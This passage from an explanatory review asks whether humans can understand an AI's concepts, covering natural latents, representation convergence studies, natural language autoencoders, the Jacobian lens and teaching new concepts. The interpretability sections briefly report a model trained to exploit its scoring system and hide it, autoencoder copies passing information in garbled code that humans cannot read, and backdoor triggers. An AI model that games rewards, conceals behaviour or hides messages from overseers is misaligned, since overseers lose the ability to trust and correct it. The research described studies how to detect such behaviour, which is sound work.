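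The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant in this sense, because any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that both mediates and is redundant a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in any sizeable region of the gas gives the same reading, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about one region by studying the molecules in another.

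The theorem is that any mediating latent determines every redundant one. Once the mediating latent $\Lambda$ is fixed at some value $\lambda$, the two parts are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both always equal $\Lambda'$, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. For example, if $\Lambda'$ were 1 with probability $q$ given $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ would disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is zero only if $q$ is 0 or 1. So each value of $\Lambda$ allows only one value of $\Lambda'$.

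The result also tolerates some error. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the number of bits that the two parts still share given $\Lambda$, and let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that can remain after seeing only one part. Then the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains given $\Lambda$ satisfies

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

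To ask a clarifying question, the AI needs its own latent to be redundant and the person's to mediate. The person's concepts then determine the AI's distinction, so some combination of them separates the readings of the instruction, and the AI could in principle build a question from that combination. If the roles are reversed, the theorem implies that the AI's model determines the human concept. A reporter needs this second direction to say whether the diamond is still in the vault.

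Redundancy is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every way the person might think. The person could, in theory, use the whole of $X_1$ as their latent. This mediates trivially, since someone who already knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. For the AI's latent to be a function of this one, $X_1$ alone must determine the AI's latent. The person could equally use $X_2$, so $X_2$ alone must determine it too. No real person thinks like this, and an AI that knew more about human thinking might be able to translate concepts that the theorem does not cover.

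Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the AI and the person would still have to find out which words go with which latents. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but it might be so complicated that nobody could state it in a sentence.

### Two batches of coin flips

Take a coin of unknown bias, and let $X_1$ be 1,000 flips of it and $X_2$ another 1,000. For a coin that is close to fair, the proportion of heads in either batch gives the bias with a standard error of

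$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016.$$

The bias is therefore approximately redundant, provided that a rough estimate of it is enough. It also mediates between the flips, because they are independent given the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the numbers for a cruder version of the bias, the median of a batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins so close to fair that the two batches could easily have different medians. Mediation is exact, so the bound is $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits.

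Suppose the AI wants to ask about the median, but the person has never heard of bias and thinks instead about how the mint shaped the coin. If their account explains everything the two batches have in common, it must also determine the median to within about 0.12 bits. The AI can therefore ask its question in terms of the coin's shape.

The AI might also track the parity of all 2,000 flips, meaning whether the total number of heads is even or odd. Someone who has seen the first batch knows that batch's parity, but the total also depends on the second batch. Unless the coin lands the same way almost every time, an even total is still about as likely as an odd one. A whole bit of uncertainty remains, so the bound is about 2 bits, which doesn't constrain a quantity that had only one bit of uncertainty to begin with. A person who thought only in terms of bias would have an excellent model of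 the coin but no concept that determined the parity.

People do have the concepts of odd and even, and anyone who could see all the flips could count the heads. So a translation may still be possible when the redundancy condition fails, but it is not guaranteed. Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one exists only when the two parts are independent given something that each part determines with certainty, and in practice most interesting cases are approximate.

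### When the AI predicts better than the person

The theorem requires the AI and the person to make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, but they may disagree about everything else. Their predictions probably come close to matching for coins, trees and bicycles. The requirement fails when the AI predicts the relevant data better than the person does, and an AI with new concepts probably has them because they improve its predictions.

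Suppose the AI takes a water sample from each end of the lake and classifies the microbes in each as type 1 or type 2. It expects the samples to match, because the whole lake is in one regime or the other. The owner has never thought about microbes and, if pressed for predictions, might treat the two results as separate coin tosses. The regime is redundant in the AI's model, since either sample reveals it. In the owner's model the samples are independent, so an empty latent mediates between them, but it cannot determine the regime. This does not contradict the theorem, because the two models make different predictions. The AI gives a mismatch a probability of zero, while the owner gives it one half.

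The AI could avoid the disagreement by considering only the data on which it and the owner agree, such as how the water looks and smells, but the guarantee would still fail. The water looks and smells the same in both regimes, so the regime would no longer be redundant.

At least in this case, the owner's ignorance seems curable. If they tested twenty pairs of samples and every pair matched, the probability of that result under their model would be $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. They would then have reason to look for something the two ends of the lake have in common. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that they would arrive at something like the AI's concept of a regime, so the owner may lack only the data. This is a practical limit, provided they can recognise the pattern once they have the data.

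*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a later work in the same line of research, shows that the most obvious extension of the theorem to predictions that nearly agree is false. In its counterexample, one agent is almost sure that a block of a million random bits is an exact copy of another block, while a second agent is almost sure that the two blocks are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about $2^{-50}$. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch that de Blanc used for his maps between ontologies. Yet the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits, and the second agent's is empty.

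The two agents may not count as nearly agreeing, since each thinks the other's theory has about one chance in a quadrillion of being right. They would also not disagree for long, because after checking 50 positions and finding a match every time, the second agent would think the two theories about equally likely. The example still shows that a small divergence between a human's predictions and an AI's does not, by itself, guarantee that they share concepts.

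Researchers have partly repaired the result. With a particular way of constructing the latents, the two agents' latents in the example still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within roughly 100 bits about what each value of a latent implies for the data. This bound generalizes, but it gets weaker as the number of variables grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers another repair, which starts with a weighted average of several models. If a latent is approximately natural for the average, and stays so when the weights change, then it is approximately natural for each model. For example, suppose one of several models of share prices outputs random numbers. Shifting the weight onto that model destroys any latent for "market conditions". An average of the AI's model of the lake and the owner's would fail in the same way, because the owner's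 model is no better than random numbers on the subject of microbes.

None of this refutes the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research programme, separates the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular kind of redundant information describes those abstractions mathematically. Minds could learn similar abstractions for reasons the mathematics leaves out, or learn different ones even though the theorems are true.

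### Measuring whether models converge

Much of the experimental evidence comes from comparing neural networks with one another. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. In one test, they gave a vision model 1,024 images and a language model the captions. Each model represents an item by its activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer. For each image, they found the ten other images with the closest activations, and they did the same for each caption. The score was the average fraction of these ten neighbours that the two models shared. It was higher for more capable language models, even though those models had learned from text.

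Part of the original evidence came from measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities between items, and these measures have proved unreliable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they inflate the scores of large models. Wide networks, which use more numbers per item, get higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so deep networks, which have more layers, get more chances at a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption went with which image and measuring how much similarity remained.

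They then checked how strongly a language model's capability correlated with its similarity to vision models. When similarity was measured with linear CKA, a widely used measure of the overall pattern, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. With the measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

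*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers found the shortest network of links that joins all 1,024 items, then counted how many links two models had in common. All 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model agreed significantly more than chance, and the pairs that agreed about neighbours also tended to agree about links. The scores fell sharply when the researchers also required the two models to agree about distances. At a moderately strict setting, only 5.8% of the neighbour score and 5.5% of the link score remained.

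That setting is stricter than "moderate" suggests. If two models share a neighbour but their distances to it differ by 1%, the neighbour counts for only about 37% of its usual value. You et al. expected stricter requirements to lower the scores. They put more weight on the finding that the advantage of more capable models also shrank as the requirements tightened.

Both studies used language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so applying the results to those systems takes some extrapolation. An AI that manages a lake would also have to predict the effects of its own actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among models that make such predictions as largely unexplored.

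### Coarse agreement and fine distinctions

In a set of 1,024 pictures, many have no really close neighbour. If only two show cars, a vision model and a language model will probably pair them up, even if one groups cars by camera angle and the other by manufacturer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement survived in larger collections. When they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, one vision model and one language model shared 13.5% of them on 1,024 items but only 0.8% on 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept their agreement as the collection grew. Agreement between images and text also held steady if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, but at 15 million items that means comparing about 150,000 neighbours per item.

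Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also found that the earlier trend towards closer agreement between language and vision models did not continue in newer language models, and that richer captions did not produce agreement on details. They compare the models to animals with different senses, such as a tick that senses gradients of heat and a bat that senses echoes.

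*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the original item, so the test is harder. Koepke and colleagues accept that the test becomes finer, but add that identical representations would pass it at any level of detail. Both points seem right, and the finer test is more relevant to clarifying questions. The owner and the AI both have a concept of a lake. The trouble comes from a distinction between two states of the same lake, and the measured agreement between images and text nearly disappears at that level of detail.

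This comparison may overstate the gap between people and AI in one respect, because people both see and read. An AI trained on both images and text might share more of people's fine distinctions than a model trained on either alone. But people have no access to much of the data an AI could use, such as continuous readings of a lake's chemistry.

Two models could have a high score even if one draws a distinction that the other cannot express. Suppose they agree completely about the neighbours of 990 items out of 1,000 and disagree completely about the other ten. Their score is 0.99, but one of them might be drawing a distinction in those ten cases that the other lacks. If an instruction depends on one of those cases, the high average does not show that the models would interpret it the same way.

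Some critics object to the philosophical reading of the evidence. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the evidence fits the more modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, which need not mean that they converge on reality itself. If people and AIs found the same structures useful, that would be enough for an AI to ask clarifying questions people understand. But they may not, because an AI that controls sluices to the millimetre can use differences that a person with a rowing boat would never need.

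Comparisons between models and people would be the most direct evidence, but they are harder to interpret. Huh and colleagues mentioned similarity to the brain only briefly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) turns the idea into a test: if capable models and brains both approach one shared representation, then whatever makes models more similar to one another should also make them more similar to human brain activity. The results here also depend on the method of comparison. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of similarity measure changed which models seemed most like the brain, and other work showing that flexible statistical fits can exaggerate the match. Even a close match would not resolve the lake problem, because a person's brain activity can differ between two situations that the person has no concept for telling apart.

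### Concepts beyond human ability

Hewitt and colleagues describe the hope that humans and AIs will automatically come to share concepts as an extrapolation from recent progress. Within a few years, language models went from barely managing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry and code, and they seemed to share more concepts with people as they improved. The researchers object that the gap can appear to close while machines are catching up with people, then widen once machines move ahead. Their example is move 37 in the second game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised experts, and it may have come from a general pattern that no human player had noticed.

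Better performance does not always require new concepts. A computer can use familiar concepts such as temperature, pressure and humidity to forecast the weather better than any person, simply because it does far more arithmetic. AlphaGo may likewise have found its move by looking further ahead. People can also learn some of the concepts that machines discover, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero did.

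The history of physics suggests that each side is partly right. Wentworth and Lorell point out that general relativity has to agree with Newtonian gravity wherever Newton's theory already predicted well. Suppose the old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and the new theory's latent variables explain everything those parts have in common. By their theorem, the new latents then determine any natural latent of the old theory, so the old theory's natural concepts survive in the new one. The theorem does not guarantee that the new theory's concepts exist in the old one. An astronomer in 1700, for example, had no concept of curved spacetime, so a relativist could not have asked about it.

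A superhuman AI could stand in the same relation to people. It would probably still have a concept that matched "diamond", because that concept helps to predict much of what happens to diamonds, so the convergence argument gives real hope for the pointers problem. It gives less hope for the lake, where the owner would need a concept that matched one of the AI's newer ones. An astronomer of 1700 could perhaps have learned relativity with a good teacher and several years of study. The convergence argument does not show that every concept an AI finds useful would be as teachable, since some might summarise more variables than a person can keep track of.

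## Putting a model's internal states into words

Even if the lake owner has no concept that matches the AI's, the AI might be able to build one out of concepts the owner does have. People often do this for one another. English has no word for the moment when a lift starts to fall and the stomach seems to lag behind, but anyone who has used a lift will recognise it from that description. On this view, existing language is enough, and an AI that cannot ask its question briefly should ask it at length.

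The owner knows every word in a description of the two regimes such as "different microbes dominate each one", but that description would stay true if the regimes swapped places. The owner would learn that the regimes differ, but not which is which. To support a question, a description has to distinguish one regime from the other, for example by naming a microbe that thrives in only one, and the owner has to be able to connect the description with something they care about.

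A longer description does not necessarily do either. Suppose the AI represents each regime by an activation of 5,000 numbers. At two seconds per number, it could read a whole activation aloud in under three hours. The owner would then have heard a complete specification of the regime in ordinary words, and would still have no idea whether they wanted it. So words can specify anything the AI represents, but it is much less clear that they can always make people understand it. Research on describing models' internal states gives some idea of how well this works in practice.

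### Explaining in the user's own vocabulary

One line of research starts with a fixed vocabulary. *Bridging the Gap* (2022), by Sarath Sreedharan, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, describes how a system with an unreadable internal model could explain its decisions using a list of concepts supplied by the user. The system learns to recognise each concept. When the user asks why it did not take some other action, it looks for a listed concept that the action requires and the situation lacks, or one that would make the action costly. The researchers tested the method on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and on variants of the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*.

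The same search can reveal that the list is too short. If an action has ever succeeded without a condition, it does not require that condition. If past successes rule out every condition the user can name and the action still fails, the failure must depend on something else. The lake AI could learn this way that clarity, depth and temperature do not explain why opening a sluice sometimes tips the lake into the second regime. It would then know that the owner's vocabulary had a gap, but not how to fill it. It could also miss the gap if the lake had so far tipped only when the water happened to be warm, because it would wrongly settle on warmth as the explanation.

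Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often start with a machine concept and look for a name for it. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation by adding together just a few of them. A person or another AI then looks at the inputs on which one direction is most active and writes a label for what they have in common. In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated this kind of labelling for single neurons of the language model GPT-2, scoring each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on further text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress a weakness that the OpenAI researchers had also pointed out, which is that a label can score well by describing something that only tends to occur alongside what the neuron responds to. If the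 first regime had mostly occurred in late summer, "late-summer conditions" would score well as a label for it, but an owner asked whether to preserve those conditions would be answering about the weather instead of the regime.

### Turning an activation into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no fixed dictionary and allows descriptions of up to a few paragraphs. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes an activation for every token at every layer. A natural language autoencoder turns one of these activations into English, then tries to recover the activation from the English alone.

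The method needs two modified copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where the numbers for an ordinary token would go. It writes four or five short passages. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passages, and a learned linear adjustment converts the reconstructor's internal state into a guess at the original activation.

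Let $h$ be the original activation and $\hat{h}$ the guess. Training tries to make the squared distance $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$ small on average. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the right answer is known for every description it reads. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: it samples descriptions and becomes more likely to write the kind that lead to good reconstructions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

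$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstructor gets this down to 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

This objective doesn't require the text to be English, or to mean anything. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never processed an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Another Claude model wrote these summaries, with instructions to list the features that a language model would be using to predict what came next. During the main training, a penalty also discouraged the verbalizer from straying too far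 from the style of the summaries. FVE was typically around 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the main training for the three Claude models they studied.

Some of the descriptions were useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and in one such case the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such examples. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that developers had deliberately trained to exploit known errors in its scoring system and to hide that it did so. Agents with access to the descriptions could identify the cause without seeing the training data. The descriptions thus provided something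 close to what the vault's owner wants from a reporter, which is information that the model has but does not disclose.

### What the missing fifth or third contains

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 does not imply that words can express 60–80% of what a model represents, or that the rest is inexpressible.

The descriptions leave out less as training continues. FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weights model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half. The limits of English therefore can't explain everything the earlier descriptions left out. The descriptions are also limited to about 500 tokens, so some of what is still missing may not have fit.

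The part that FVE counts as explained need not be expressible to people. In early experiments without the preparatory summaries, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text while their FVE continued to rise. The two copies had apparently found a way of passing information to each other that no human reader could follow. Nor does a higher FVE always go with a more informative description. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout than those for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of the five tests of whether they recovered known information. (The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is a loose one.)

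Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Suppose activations are scaled so that their average squared distance from their overall mean is 1, and the activations for the two lake regimes each lie at a squared distance of 0.001 from the midpoint between them. A verbalizer that described both as "a balanced lake" would lead the reconstructor to guess the midpoint, which would lower the FVE for those activations by 0.001. If only one activation in a thousand concerned the lake, the overall FVE would fall by a millionth. Training would barely reward the verbalizer for mentioning the one difference that mattered to the AI's plans, and it could reach an FVE of 0.99 without ever doing so.

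The garbled runs raise the worry that fluent descriptions could also carry a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the gap did not widen during training. A code that depended on particular English words would probably not have survived translation, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the sentences. Condensing a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions lowered FVE much more, but these changes delete content and would lower FVE even without a hidden code.

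### Picking out a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that even if the text states its information openly, it could still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, one clause of a description lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and another claims that the model has decided to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor. In that case, deleting the clause about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructor's guess. A description can therefore score well by identifying the right state, even if it misexplains the state's role.

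They contrast this with an older experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model appeared to represent Texas before answering "Austin". Researchers suppressed the feature they had labelled "Texas" and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" label had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way. Reconstruction offers no such test. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model got to Austin.

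Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth matters to the score. When they deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the input were also worth more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewarded closeness to the input rather than truth. They add that the rate of false claims stayed flat during training, although an objective that favoured accuracy should have lowered it. Both sides agree that the trends are noisy. The deletions also covered only claims about the input, so they don't directly test claims such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

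The intervention experiments are stronger evidence because they could have failed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a second experiment, the model's instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model in the same way made odd answers much more common. This result is harder to explain as the edited word carrying over into the output, because the edit contained no number. The researchers warn that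 the model's behaviour in this set-up is brittle and that they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but think it could be something other than a belief about rewards, such as a representation of the instructions.

Their objection also matters for clarifying questions, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model and already has the model's concepts. "The Lone Star State" picks out Texas only for someone who knows the nickname. If the lake AI had a verbalizer, it might describe the first regime as "what follows a dry autumn when the layers mix late". The reconstructor would recover the right activation because it has the concept of what does follow, but the owner would read the same words and think of a dry autumn. Successful reconstruction shows that a system that already has a concept can recover it from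 a text, but a clarifying question has to be understood by someone who lacks the concept.

The descriptions are also less reliable about details than about themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more often right, and they advise reading for themes, especially those that recur across neighbouring tokens. For example, descriptions of a text about Korean historical records correctly gave its theme, but one of them named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. In the lake case, the theme is the condition of the lake, which the owner already knows, while the distinction the AI has to convey is a detail.

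Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part that explains it, and treating the explanation as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervention. They note that such tests are hardest to find for the most important uses, such as detecting whether a model suspects that it is being tested, because nobody can observe the belief itself. Testing is easier in the lake example, where researchers could alter the AI's representation of the regime and see whether its choice of plan changed. A change would confirm that the description was about the right state, though the owner might not understand the description any better.

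### Words a model is ready to say

A verbalizer is a separate network and can invent things. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic method, the Jacobian lens, which gets words from the model's own workings. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in which changing an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later.

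To find these directions, the researchers consider a tiny change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in a text. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation $h_{\text{final},t'}$ at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number at the end moves for a small change in each number at the start. They average it over positions and over a thousand sample texts:

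$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ gives a rough estimate of its effect on the final layer, which the model's output matrix converts into a score for every token. $J_\ell$ is averaged across texts because an activation in one text might lead to a word for reasons specific to that text. The average captures a general disposition to say the word.

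The top words on the list are often ones the model never writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the components for "spider" and "ant", the answer became "6". So the lens finds concepts that the model reasons with, at least in cases like this one.

Such words account for little of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 token directions were typically active at a time, and that together they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. The model seems to report from this small part. In one experiment, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers split the representation of each concept into a part made of a few token directions, with a median of only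 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

That leaves at least 90% of the variance outside what the lens captures, but this figure does not measure the share of the model's processing that lies outside, let alone the share of its knowledge. The researchers tested the processing indirectly by suppressing the ten most active token directions at each position. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell close to zero under the heaviest suppression. Much of the processing outside may be routine, since the features that the lens does not capture mostly track grammar and similar bookkeeping.

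Whether an activation counts as "outside" also depends on how many words one allows. The token directions usually span the whole space of activations, so a weighted sum of enough of them, with some weights negative, can reproduce any activation exactly. An activation lies outside when no short list of words comes close to it. This partly supports the view that long descriptions suffice, but a sum of thousands of weighted tokens would be no more useful to the owner than the 5,000 numbers.

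Each direction in the lens stands for a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". "Prompt injection" shows up as two unconnected words, though it is a single concept, a trick in which someone hides instructions in the text an AI reads. Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the template lens, they took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that each word would naturally continue. The average activation at the end of a word's passages, after some statistical adjustment, gives a direction for the whole word. This worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the original lens got much worse as concepts got longer. For the oracle lens, they trained a model to propose whole phrases whose directions add up to the activation. The lens explained 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling. Given a piece of faulty code, it produced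 "delete keys while iterating", a fair description of the bug.

Neither extension puts the lake's regimes into words by itself. A template needs passages in which the word would come next, and nobody has written or could write such passages for a regime that has no name. The oracle lens might assemble a name from several phrases, but it still gives a list rather than a sentence. Gurnee and colleagues note that seeing "spider", "legs" and "eight" together does not show how the model relates them. A clarifying question must convey those relations, because "Keep the first kind of microbe and lose the second" contains the same words as the opposite instruction.

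### Unspoken is not unsayable

All of these methods measure what a particular model or tool puts into words, and either can leave something out for reasons that have little to do with the limits of language. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Claude continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of the length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same passage and the model answered "46". The length was easy to put into words, but the model had not brought it into the form it reports from until someone asked.

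A model might be unable to report something even when asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to state the trigger, although other techniques can detect it. If the trigger were an odd phrase or a date, a researcher who found it could describe it in a sentence. The choice of layer also matters. In the investigation of the model that exploited its scoring system, the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring system.

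The best candidates for concepts that humans lack are the lens readings that make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues report that at some positions they cannot interpret the top words in the lens. They do not know whether these words are noise, reflect concepts without a single-token name, or reflect real content that they are failing to recognise. Even if the content is real, this would not show that humans are unable in principle to recognise it, since someone else might, or the same people might after more study.

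The successes are equally hard to generalise from. The researchers already had words for rabbits, Russian, rewards and line lengths, and without those words nobody could have checked the results. A method could do very well on every test of this kind and still fail on every concept that people lack. To test the claim that words are enough, researchers would have to describe a distinction that readers cannot already draw, then ask the readers to sort new cases using the description.

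The internal states of language models may also be unusually easy to put into words, because these models learn mostly from human text and produce only text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this may be why the representations they found are tied to words, and predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual counterpart. An AI that learned from water chemistry data and acts by moving sluices would be less likely to have working concepts in a form close to speech.

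### Building the question

The lake AI could still try to write its question with these tools. It would imagine the lake in each regime, have a verbalizer describe the two resulting activations, and ask the owner which description fits what they want.

Before asking, the AI could check whether the descriptions contain the distinction. If the reconstructor turns both texts into nearly the same activation, but the original activations differ in a way that changes the AI's plan, the texts have left the distinction out. Sreedharan and Kambhampati's method does the equivalent for a list of concepts. The check would keep the AI from concluding that the instruction was clear, as it might if it compared the two states only after translating them into words. Passing the check is weak evidence that a person would understand the distinction, because the reconstructor is a copy of the AI. A better test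 would be to give the texts to people who know as little about microbes as the owner does and have them sort records of other lakes into the two regimes. If they sort no better than chance, they have not learned the distinction from the descriptions.

They would have to do a good deal better than chance. Suppose the owner has a preference between the regimes but understands the descriptions imperfectly, so that their answer matches the intended reading with probability $p$. Acting on the answer is then worth

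$$10p - 30(1-p) = 40p - 30,$$

while plan C is worth 4 without asking. The answer is useful only if $p$ is above 0.85. At 0.9 the question gains 2 out of a possible 6, before counting the owner's time, and at 0.8 an AI that trusted the answer would end up with 2 and would have done better to keep quiet. Descriptions that get the theme right and the details often wrong are unlikely to clear that bar unless someone checks the details first.

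## Teaching humans new concepts by example and by new words

If no description in familiar words conveys the difference between the regimes, the AI could try to teach the owner a new concept. It could show them records from many lakes, say which regime each lake was in, and make up a name for each regime. If it called the first regime "brell", an owner who had learned to tell the regimes apart could understand the question "Do you want the lake to stay brell?" People learn much of their vocabulary this way. For instance, most children learn the word "dog" from examples, without hearing a definition.

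### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues treat understanding an AI as a communication problem, in which people need words for machine concepts and machines need words for human ones. They argue for new words even though existing ones may be able to describe any concept, because the descriptions could be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a whole description every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Similarly, if the first regime were named "brell", the owner could say "keep it brell unless the fish start dying".

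The two sides are closer than they seem, because a name is only a convenient abbreviation. The owner still has to learn to tell the regimes apart, either from examples or from a very long description.

Hewitt and colleagues also consider which concepts are worth naming. A word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, and a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. A name for the precise state of this lake at noon today would be too specific to be worth learning, but the regimes seem to be at about the right level of generality, provided that they occur in other lakes or return in this one.

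A new word can also discourage people from assuming they already understand a machine's concept. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new label, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Similarly, if the lake AI called the first regime "healthy", the owner would answer at once and might misunderstand the question, but if it said "brell", the owner would at least ask what the word meant.

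The need for new words depends on how many concepts machines have that people lack, and chess programs provide some evidence on both sides. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although the program learned only by playing itself. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers, which they describe as drifting toward alien representations. The fall shows that human concepts are harder to decode in the deeper layers, but the network may have finished using them by then. To show that it has also formed concepts people lack, researchers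 would have to extract one and test whether anyone could learn it.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach new concepts from AlphaZero to four of the world's best chess players. The work first appeared in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and represent it as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in the space of the network's activations.

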